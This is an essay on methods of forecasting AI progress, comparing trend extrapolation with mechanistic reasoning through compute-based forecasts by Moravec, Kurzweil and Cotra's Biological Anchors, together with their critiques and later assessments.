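# Trend extrapolation and mechanistic insight in forecasts of AI progress

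## Two ways to forecast AI progress

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, which techniques will make that possible, when it will happen, and what effects it will have. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass for a human about 30% of the time in a short typed conversation. In the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, researchers predicted that ten people could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. Investors, governments and people who worry about the dangers of AI now rely on these kinds of forecasts, many of which come from the people who build the systems. Most forecasters extend a measured trend or reason from a view of what intelligence requires, and many do both.

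### Basic terms

A *builder* is a person who designs or trains AI systems. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who worked on speech and text recognition, is a builder, but Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field in the 1960s, was not. A *trajectory call* is a public claim about where AI is heading, by what route, or by when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites an example from 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026".

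*Trend extrapolation* is forecasting by extending a measured curve. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on a capability score, and projected that three more years would add about 1.65 units, bringing the score to roughly 4.4 by October 2028. *Mechanistic insight* is forecasting from a view of how intelligence or learning works and what it needs. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, forecasts this way when he argues that language models cannot reach human level because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan.

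The curves mostly track either what goes into an AI system or how well it performs. Modern systems learn by *training*, in which a computer repeatedly runs the model on many examples, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error a little. *Compute* is the amount of calculation it takes to train a model or run the finished one. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, puts the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second. A person has lived for about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30, so he estimates thirty years of human learning at about 10^24 FLOP.

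A *doubling time* is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the training compute of the most advanced models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, a four- to fivefold increase each year. Even doubling every six months gives 28 doublings in fourteen years, an increase by a factor of about 270 million.

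A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models and track scores over time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024, several models scored above 86%, compared with about 90% for human experts. Benchmark scores have a maximum, so the trend stops being informative once the best models score close to it.

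### The 2014 classification

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorted prediction methods into six categories.

| Method | How the forecaster reaches a conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | States what drives the outcome and works out the result | Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos", which explains evolution and technology by a single mechanism |
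| Non-causal model | Extends a pattern without explaining it | Moore's law |
| Outside view | Groups similar cases and applies their shared pattern to a new one | Transistor counts, disk sizes and network capacity grew exponentially, so AI will too |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from concepts about what is possible | John Lucas's 1961 argument that Gödel's theorem rules out AI |
| Expert judgement | Bridges gaps in the argument with a specialist's feel for the field | The Dartmouth proposal |
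| Non-expert judgement | Bridges the same gaps without that background | Dreyfus's 1965 critique |

Trend extrapolation is a non-causal model, and it overlaps with the outside view when a forecaster applies a curve from one field to another. Mechanistic insight includes causal models and philosophical arguments. It also relies heavily on expert judgement, because nobody has a complete theory of learning. An AI developer who says that a technique will never work is often drawing on intuition from years of experiments.

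Trend forecasts also rely on judgement. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who expects AI when computers reach a certain level of power and uses Moore's law to estimate the year. Moore's law gives the year the hardware arrives, but the expert is still judging that this much hardware will lead to AI, and the forecast is no more reliable than that judgement.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast combines the two methods, and people have classified it under each. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs around 10^16 operations per second, combined that with Moore's law, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument before him. Erdil, who also divides AI forecasting into two methods, classifies Kurzweil's forecast as reasoning from first principles because it starts from what a brain needs. Armstrong and colleagues regard the continuation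 of exponential trends in computing as his main model.

The RAND review gives a more recent list of methods: expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, compute-centric models, and trend extrapolation. This list does not closely match the six. Surveys and markets pool the views of people who may have used any method. Compute-centric models estimate how much compute human-level AI needs and then project when developers will have it, so they combine the two methods by design.

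### Testing a trend that has no stated cause

A trend extrapolation is harder to criticize than a causal model, whose assumptions can be attacked one by one, because it assumes only that the pattern will continue. Armstrong and colleagues proposed a *counterfactual resiliency* check for such cases. It tests whether the model would still have held if history had gone somewhat differently, in ways that ordinary knowledge of history allows. The person running the check can change the events used as inputs while keeping the outcome fixed, or change the outcome while keeping the inputs fixed. If either is easy to do, then the model is wrong, some accepted fact is wrong, or the model depends on an unstated assumption.

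They tried it on the economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the timing of humanity's past transformations (in brain size, hunting, agriculture and industry) to predict the next one, supposedly an AI revolution. Those transformations could easily have happened at other times. Climate or geography could have confined early humans and shifted the start of farming. Industry might have begun earlier, though probably more slowly, in ancient Greece, or later in a Europe without large coal reserves. Each of these changes would move Hanson's date, though none has much bearing on how hard AI is to build.

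Moore's law does much better. In 1965 Gordon Moore published the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, and people use the name loosely for the steady growth of computing power per dollar. The trend has already survived several changes of technology, and it would probably have continued even if a leading chip company had gone bankrupt early or engineers had missed one particular transistor design. Armstrong and colleagues found no reliable way to break it so long as technological civilisation endured. The only possible hidden assumption they identified was a free market. Some people argue that Soviet computers did not follow the law, and Russian machines certainly fell far behind Western ones.

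This result deserves some caution. The three authors note that there is no consensus on why Moore's law works, and that this is one reason it is so hard to imagine the trend breaking. A trend may therefore pass the check because it is robust, or because the person running the check does not know what could break it. Identifying a cause can suggest a plausible way to break a trend, as *Slowing Moore's Law* shows. Cheaper processors depend on ever more advanced chip factories, which are expensive, concentrated in few hands and vulnerable to government action, so global regulation of those factories could slow the trend.

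The check also covers only the trend. Even if Moore's law were perfectly resilient, the inference from cheap computing to human-level AI could still be wrong.

### How the two methods mix

Forecasting by extending a curve still requires some theory, because the forecaster has to choose which curve to extend, and that choice is a claim about what matters. Candidates include compute, benchmark scores and the length of task that a model can handle. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds another, which is to extend AI revenue until it makes up most of world GDP. These curves may give different dates.

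Forecasters also choose the shape of the curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. This doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR fitted an exponential to the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve, with one component for base models and another for reasoning (the newer practice of working through a problem step by step before answering). The researchers acknowledged that the plateau was "baked into" their model, which assumes that progress levels off without another breakthrough as big as reasoning.

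OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper came out in February 2026, and these models stayed on the exponential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) presents this as a real-time debunking. That was premature, because the two curves give similar projections until about July 2026. METR's figures for November 2026 do favour the exponential, showing faster growth and no plateau. In February, though, the two camps disagreed about breakthroughs, and the existing data could not settle that disagreement.

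An extrapolation can contain a theory that is easy to miss. Erdil quotes an influential 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who expected computers to be most productive where a programmer can specify the problem. He reasonably treats this as a projection from the AI of the day, but it is also a claim about how computers work. Deep learning overturned that claim, and language models now do many tasks even though no human understands the computations inside them.

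Armstrong and colleagues distinguish achievements that take *grind*, meaning hard work and resources that will almost surely succeed eventually, from those that take *insight*, meaning new and unexpected ideas. Grind is fairly predictable. Their extreme example is Moore's law, where the efforts of many engineers average out to smooth growth. Most forecasts based on Moore's law make the major assumption that grind is also enough for AI. Armstrong and colleagues thought that few forecasts had made a convincing case for this. One kind that had was proposals to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

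Their example of an insight problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and they asked how anyone would predict the date of its solution. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026 that he had found working with the company's AI model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. It would be hard to find a compute curve from 2014 that predicted that month, so the remark about unpredictability holds up. But the line between the two categories looks less firm than it did, because a standard example of an insight problem was solved with the help of a system that is itself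 partly a product of grind. A forecaster who sorts problems into the two categories may have to re-sort them as the tools improve.

Mechanistic insight also depends on trend extrapolation, since a claim about what intelligence requires doesn't include a date. Erdil's own forecast uses both. He treats the brain as proof that four things are enough for any cognitive task: 10^15 FLOP per second to run, 10^24 FLOP to train, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime of learning, and a good enough learning algorithm. He argues from the size of the genome that the algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes. Finding it must take much less than 10^45 FLOP, a thermodynamic limit on the useful computation in all of evolution. In March 2025 he judged that, for most tasks, developers could meet every condition except the need for a good enough algorithm.

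To turn this into a date, he supposes that the compute needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between what the field had already used, somewhere from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45. He then estimates that the cumulative total will grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, that covers three of the fifteen remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The requirements come from mechanistic reasoning and the thousandfold growth from extrapolation, but the even spread over fifteen orders of magnitude is an assumption made for lack of knowledge, and the answer depends on it heavily.

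### The four parts of a call

A forecast of AI's trajectory usually combines several claims, some of which can prove right while others prove wrong. Four are worth scoring separately, rather than judging the forecaster simply right or wrong: *direction* (what will become possible), *route* (by which technique), *date* (when) and *consequence* (with what effects). This split is the report's own, not an established scheme in the forecasting literature. The closest scheme is in the RAND review, where Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable effects on society. Their stages leave out the route, which matters a good deal when the forecaster builds the systems.

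Dreyfus's 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI* shows why a forecast's date, direction and route need to be judged separately. It ridiculed the field, and Armstrong and colleagues call much of it astoundingly prescient. Dreyfus did well on date, correctly predicting that the optimism of the day would fade and that a decent chess computer was a long way off. He also saw that ambiguity and context in language would cause serious trouble for the programs of the time. He failed on direction, writing that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines. Digital computers went on to beat every human at chess. His record on route is mixed, since the methods of 1965 did run into the obstacles he described, but later progress came on digital machines and not on the "non-digital automata" he recommended.

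The date when AI reaches a capability can also differ from the date when it has major effects. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct, as Sarma and colleagues observe. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The framing of the questions probably explains some of that 69-year gap, but a critic who scored one forecast against the other's milestone would get a badly wrong result.

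Direction is the easiest part of a forecast to get right, because a claim that something will happen eventually cannot be proven wrong while there is still time left. A predicted date can be proven wrong once it passes. A forecaster who has often been right about direction but gave no dates has therefore shown less than that record suggests, and a builder who missed a date by twenty years may still have picked the right technique. Many forecasts also omit some parts. LeCun's argument that language models cannot reach human level concerns the route, while his 2024 remark that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" concerns the date. Events could refute either claim without refuting the other.

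## Dating human-level AI from computing power

The compute-centric forecasts of human-level AI rest on one short calculation, which gives the time that steady growth takes to close the gap between the compute available and the compute required:

date = start + doubling time × log2(compute required ÷ compute available)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. A 1,000-fold gap takes about ten doublings, so with a doubling time of two years the machine arrives about twenty years after the start. "Available" computing power usually means what some budget can buy, and the doubling time can reflect cheaper chips, bigger budgets, better algorithms or a combination of these.

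The forecast is much less sensitive to errors in the compute requirement than to errors in the doubling time. Because the requirement sits inside the logarithm, getting it wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or under seven years at two years each. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a forecaster who assumes two years when the truth is one will predict twice the true wait, even if the other inputs are correct. Critics have still focused mostly on the requirement. They have one good reason to do so, which is that the formula assumes some finite amount of compute would be enough. If the methods of the day would fail on any computer, the formula cannot produce a date.

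### Moravec's million-fold gap

Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that AI was disappointing people because its computers were about a million times too weak. He thought intelligence could not be all that hard to construct, since something like it had evolved separately in mammals, birds and octopuses. He also compared AI to early aviation, writing, "With enough power anything will fly." Designing an efficient aircraft from theory is slow, whereas a crude one with a strong engine gets off the ground and gives its builders something to improve.

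To compare a brain with a computer, he used a common unit: the number of different states a machine could move to next, expressed in bits, divided by the time the move takes. The PDP-10, the standard computer of the big AI laboratories, ran about one instruction per microsecond. Each instruction specified one of 32 operations, one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations, which makes 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions end in the same state, and correcting for that reduced his figure to 8.5 million bits per second.

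For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to switch once per millisecond. That gives 40×10^12 bits per second, "about a million times" the PDP-10. With the corrected PDP-10 figure the ratio is nearer five million, a difference of only a couple of doublings. He got a similar answer from vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to million-pixel images every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this figure by a factor of ten because a programmed computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

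Moravec based his date for human-level AI on the falling price of electronics. He listed the cost of a transistor from $100 in 1951 to a twentieth of a cent in the pocket calculators of 1976, and concluded that the price of an electronic function fell tenfold every five years. In 1976, $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. He estimated that human-level AI would need a million, so prices had to fall by a factor of 1,000. At the rate he had measured, that would take 15 years, which points to 1991.

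Moravec's ten-year forecast assumed that cheap microprocessors would set off a price war like the one then under way in calculators. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the first five years and the usual tenfold in the next five. The past trend did not include the faster early fall, which was his guess about how the market would behave.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, a founder of the field and head of Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the date on the essay. He wrote that there was no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of the time, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence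 and perhaps human-level vision.

McCarthy was denying that the compute requirement in the formula is a single number. It depends on what researchers know, so it might be infinite with the ideas of 1976, but with the right ideas it might be smaller than what the laboratory already owned. Moravec had no curve for that knowledge. McCarthy still shared the general optimism and conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

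McCarthy's best argument was that Moravec's claim could be tested. Moravec had written that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which the machines of the time were too slow to run. McCarthy called this "simply false". If speed were the only obstacle to machine vision, a slow computer should be able to do it slowly. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture of a million pixels would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and he had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine would cut it to about nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision was known, someone should therefore have been able to demonstrate it.

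This argument works well against the claim that researchers already had the solutions, but less well against Moravec's other claim, that people with fast machines find solutions sooner because they can compare many schemes by experiment. At 44 hours per picture, a single demonstration is feasible, but a thousand trials run one after another would take about five years.

Each of them turned out to be about half right. The ideas of 1976 did not produce human-level AI when the hardware improved. But the methods that eventually worked took enormous amounts of compute to develop, and nobody has shown a human-level program that would run on a PDP-10. The two builders had access to the same machines and looked at the same numbers in the same month, yet they disagreed sharply about how to reach human-level AI.

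### Later anchors: Moravec again, and Kurzweil

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used the same method with different inputs and estimated that human-level AI would require 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The sentence containing this forecast appears in the discussion under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long attack on forecasts of this kind written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk.

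Ten years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the part of the nervous system that robot-vision researchers could best imitate. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections on each image and handles about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

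Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak, because his only support for the one-thirtieth is that it makes the numbers agree. His record of robot vision is better evidence, because it shows ability rising with each step in computing power, at least in the field he knew best. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track grey-scale patches at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS.

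| Forecast | Requirement (operations per second) | Machine that reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | 1986 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million; $1,000 | before 2010; by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2×10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 |

Each time Moravec revised his requirement, it rose about tenfold, which added about five years to the forecast. The change in budget mattered more, because going from a million-dollar machine to a $1,000 one requires ten more doublings of computing power per dollar. He justified the smaller budget by asking why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. That was reasonable for a machine that does only one person's work, but it overlooked how much companies would pay to train a system once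 and then copy it. Yet in the same paper, Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to learn from big training sets and pass the results to many robots. He never added the cost of that training to his estimate.

By 1998, Moravec's 1976 hardware forecast had failed badly. Tens of millions of dollars bought a few trillion instructions per second that year, so a million dollars bought about a tenth of what he had predicted for 1986. His 1988 hardware forecast did much better. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions published by the writer Gwern, calls the prediction for a $1,000 machine remarkably accurate.

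Kurzweil's version used a higher requirement and a faster curve. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023 and to have ten billion times its power by 2049. That is 33 doublings in 26 years, or about one every nine months. Around 2004 Yudkowsky asked him why the curve would stay on track once AIs could do chip research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the faster research was what would keep it on track. He was treating the curve as fixed and assuming that whatever was needed to maintain it would happen.

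Hardware prices allow a rough check of both men's forecasts. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, according to a review on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten (2022). For a $1,000 machine that runs for three years, that is about 10^12 FLOP per second, or perhaps 10^13 after allowing for idle time and the seller's overheads. Moravec's forecast of 10^13 by 2030 looks about right or even late. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 looks too high by a factor of roughly a thousand. His date for human-level AI, 2029, has not arrived and is no longer an unusual forecast. If it proves right, $1,000 computers will have had little to do with it, because AI companies got large amounts of compute by spending billions of dollars.

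### Cotra's Biological Anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, redid the calculation for modern machine learning. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's main improvement on Moravec and Kurzweil was to estimate the computing power needed to train a system as well as to run it. She was a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy and did not build AI systems herself, but the report grew out of discussions with two people who did, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. She was clear that the conclusions were her own.

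She started from 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, the same figure Erdil later used. It comes from around 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each passing a signal about once per second, with each signal equivalent to roughly one FLOP. The plausible range is 10^13 to 10^17. She multiplied the figure by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so her model uses 10^16.

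Next she estimated how many *parameters* it would have, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected a human-speed model to do this between 0.1 and 10 times a second. From these ratios she settled on about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training then costs

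training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the compute per second of the model's experience, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with P at a rate fitted to past experiments. H is the *effective horizon*, the seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback.

The horizon, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A customer-service call lasts minutes, but she thought a model could learn most of the skill by predicting one word at a time, so H might be close to a second. Learning how to learn, or how to plan over years, might need feedback as slow as evolution's, with one example per generation. If we assume one training example per parameter for simplicity, the formula gives 10^16 × 3×10^14 = 3×10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon. Her median estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon.

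She also considered three quite different anchors and gave each a weight. The table uses Alexander's round numbers for the neural-network rows.

| Anchor | Assumption | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Same network, slower feedback | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Same network, very slow feedback | 10^36 | 15% |
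| Lifetime | What one brain computes by about age 32 | 10^24, raised to about 10^27 | 5% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All animal brain activity since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Cotra expressed doubts about the last three. She raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 had needed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading and AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft*, about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Even the raised figure implied that a company could probably have built transformative AI for $30 million to $1 billion, and she thought that rich companies would already have done so. She tested the genome anchor on mice. If a mouse genome's worth of parameters were enough, training a model to pick up a new video game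 as well as a mouse-sized brain should allow would cost just over $2 million, but nobody had managed it despite various attempts.

The last step was to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two to three years and that the price of computing power would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that.

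If the training requirement starts at 10^33 FLOP, better algorithms cut it to about 2.5×10^32 by 2025. In that year, a billion dollars buys 4×10^26 FLOP at Cotra's forecast price. The requirement is about 600,000 times larger, a gap of 19 doublings. Rising spending, falling prices and better algorithms together provide about 1.3 doublings a year, so closing the gap takes about fifteen years, to 2040. The longer horizons and the evolution anchor push the overall result later. Cotra's distribution gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

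According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the report's dates are for when the compute for transformative AI becomes attainable, not for when someone uses it successfully.

### What the post-mortems found

By 2022, Cotra had shortened her own median forecast to 2040. In 2026, Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox had graded a successor model by the researcher Tom Davidson against measurements from Epoch AI. Those measurements put the growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3.0. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, roughly the measured growth in physical compute alone.

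Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, which is impressive because a billion-dollar training run seemed strange in 2020. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithms, where she assumed gains of about 30% a year and Epoch measured 200%, or a threefold gain. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also gives a threefold figure, for how much the cost of developing a model falls each year.

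Cotra warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two or three years, because she expected progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark to be faster than progress towards transformative AI.

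Cotra's adjustment explains only part of the error. Even halving the required computation every 16 months is a gain of about 68% a year, well short of 200%. She also applied a well-measured trend in the computation needed to match AlexNet to a different problem. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

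Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. Starting in 2020, crossing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives a date of 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2032. This calculation is simplified, since it uses one target and a constant rate. Cotra's projected growth slows after 2025 to about 2.5-fold a year on the assumptions above, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude take about 30 years, close to her published median. An error of a full order of magnitude in the anchor moves the date by only about two years at 3.6-fold growth and one year at 10.7-fold.

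When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave human-level AI around 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, and he finds the history encouraging for forecasters, since correcting a couple of inputs would have produced a prescient forecast. I think that reading needs some caution, because we don't yet know whether either the corrected model or current opinion is right, and the model's anchors, unlike its growth rates, are mostly untested.

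GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. By the same arithmetic, 10.7-fold annual growth brings the equivalent to roughly 10^29 by the end of 2026. That is past the lifetime anchor, even with Cotra's thousandfold increase, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has happened yet, so her scepticism about that anchor has held up so far. The short-horizon anchor, at 10^30 to 10^31, would be reached in about 2027 or 2028 if growth continues.

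Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds but are not human-level. He seems to confuse the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of experience a model needs for feedback during training. In her customer-service example, the horizon is far shorter than the task.

Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could test the assumptions, but testing them did not reveal the weak one. In his 2022 review, Alexander tried faster algorithmic progress, slower price falls, a tenth of the maximum budget, lower economic growth and different weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is weak evidence that the forecast was robust, because faster algorithmic progress made the date earlier and most of the other changes made it later, so the effects partly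 cancelled.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model really depended on one or two inputs. He thought the main one was Moore's law, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also pointed out that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered the halving times as single fixed values. This mattered because the halving times multiply the whole predicted wait for human-level AI.

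### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the method itself in December 2021. His essay is a dialogue with invented versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, so their answers are his guesses at what the real ones would say.

His first premise is that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph. If either of the others is unknown, the forecast fails. This generalizes a point McCarthy made in 1976.

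The second premise is that we cannot use the brain to fill in the missing function. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. AI systems use energy completely differently from brains, and Yudkowsky argued that they will use computation completely differently too. The analogy is a good reason not to treat the brain's computing power as a requirement. It is a weaker reason to ignore compute, because AI performance has tended to rise as researchers got more compute, as Moravec's robots showed, and there is no comparable record for watts.

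Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made a version of this reply in the most popular comment under the essay. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few, and he read the evidence as showing that hardware drove more of the improvement. More compute also helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments.

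Yudkowsky's third premise is that methods change in ways that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress does not capture. When he applied the assumed rate to the past, it implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2 with 2017 techniques and about twice the compute, or reached professional level at Go with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the compute used by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found both implications absurd. Vanessa Kosoy pressed Shulman on the same point, asking whether chatbots in the style of the 1960s program ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

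Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps, and new algorithms mainly extend that range. Old and new methods perform similarly at small scale, but the old ones stop improving as compute grows. On this view, the backtests fail for the reason Yudkowsky gave, but progress can still look smooth against compute because researchers keep finding the next method soon after the hardware makes it useful. Whether they will always find it in time is an empirical question, and Kosoy doubted that the relation would hold across very different algorithms.

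The fourth premise is that knowledge accumulates, so the computing power needed to build a mind by the best known method keeps falling, and an estimate based on today's method will tend to be too high. Yudkowsky had his invented opponents object that an estimate that is predictably too high is at least a soft upper bound, and therefore informative. He replied that it might not be a bound at all, because scaling up the GPT design might not produce human-level intelligence. But then the estimate is not predictably too high either. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this and separated his claim that the biological estimate gave very little information about dates from his view, reached in other ways, that Cotra's dates were too late.

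Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the weaker use. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he objected that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. He wrote elsewhere that the method was about "bounding, not pinpointing" the date, which fairly describes what a range from 10^24 to 10^41 can support, though many readers still came away with the year 2052.

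Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, a quip that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2052 fits. So does the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though Vinge knew the quip and may have been joking. Moravec's forecast fits less well, and his case led to an argument about what he had predicted.

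The fictional Moravec in the dialogue forecasts strong AI in about 2010. Gwern pointed out in the comments that Moravec's 1998 paper treats cheap hardware as a precondition for the research, not as the date of its success. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998, as the earlier forecast came to look less likely. Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading, because the sentence in *Mind Children* about 2010 concerns the date of a $10 million computer. He read Moravec as expecting major effects between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, found that the book predicts human equivalence on a personal computer in 40 years, or 2028.

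None of the passages quoted in the exchange supports 2010 as a date for human-level AI. If the date was 2028, the forecast looked 40 years ahead and its deadline has not passed. The 1976 essay would have been a better target for Yudkowsky. It put human equivalence within reach in ten years, which turned out to be wrong, and a ten-year forecast also breaks Platt's law.

By 2026 Yudkowsky's objection also had a mixed record. Bio Anchors had forecast too late a date, as he expected, mainly because it misjudged the growth of knowledge, for which he had said there was no usable graph. But the change of method he predicted has not come. Developers still train large neural networks by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used for GPT-3, and the addition of reasoning in 2024 extended that approach without replacing it. He had also suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at about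 the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have, but later models have gone far beyond that. He based this suspicion on a view of what such networks can learn, which a graph of computing power could not have confirmed or refuted in 2021.

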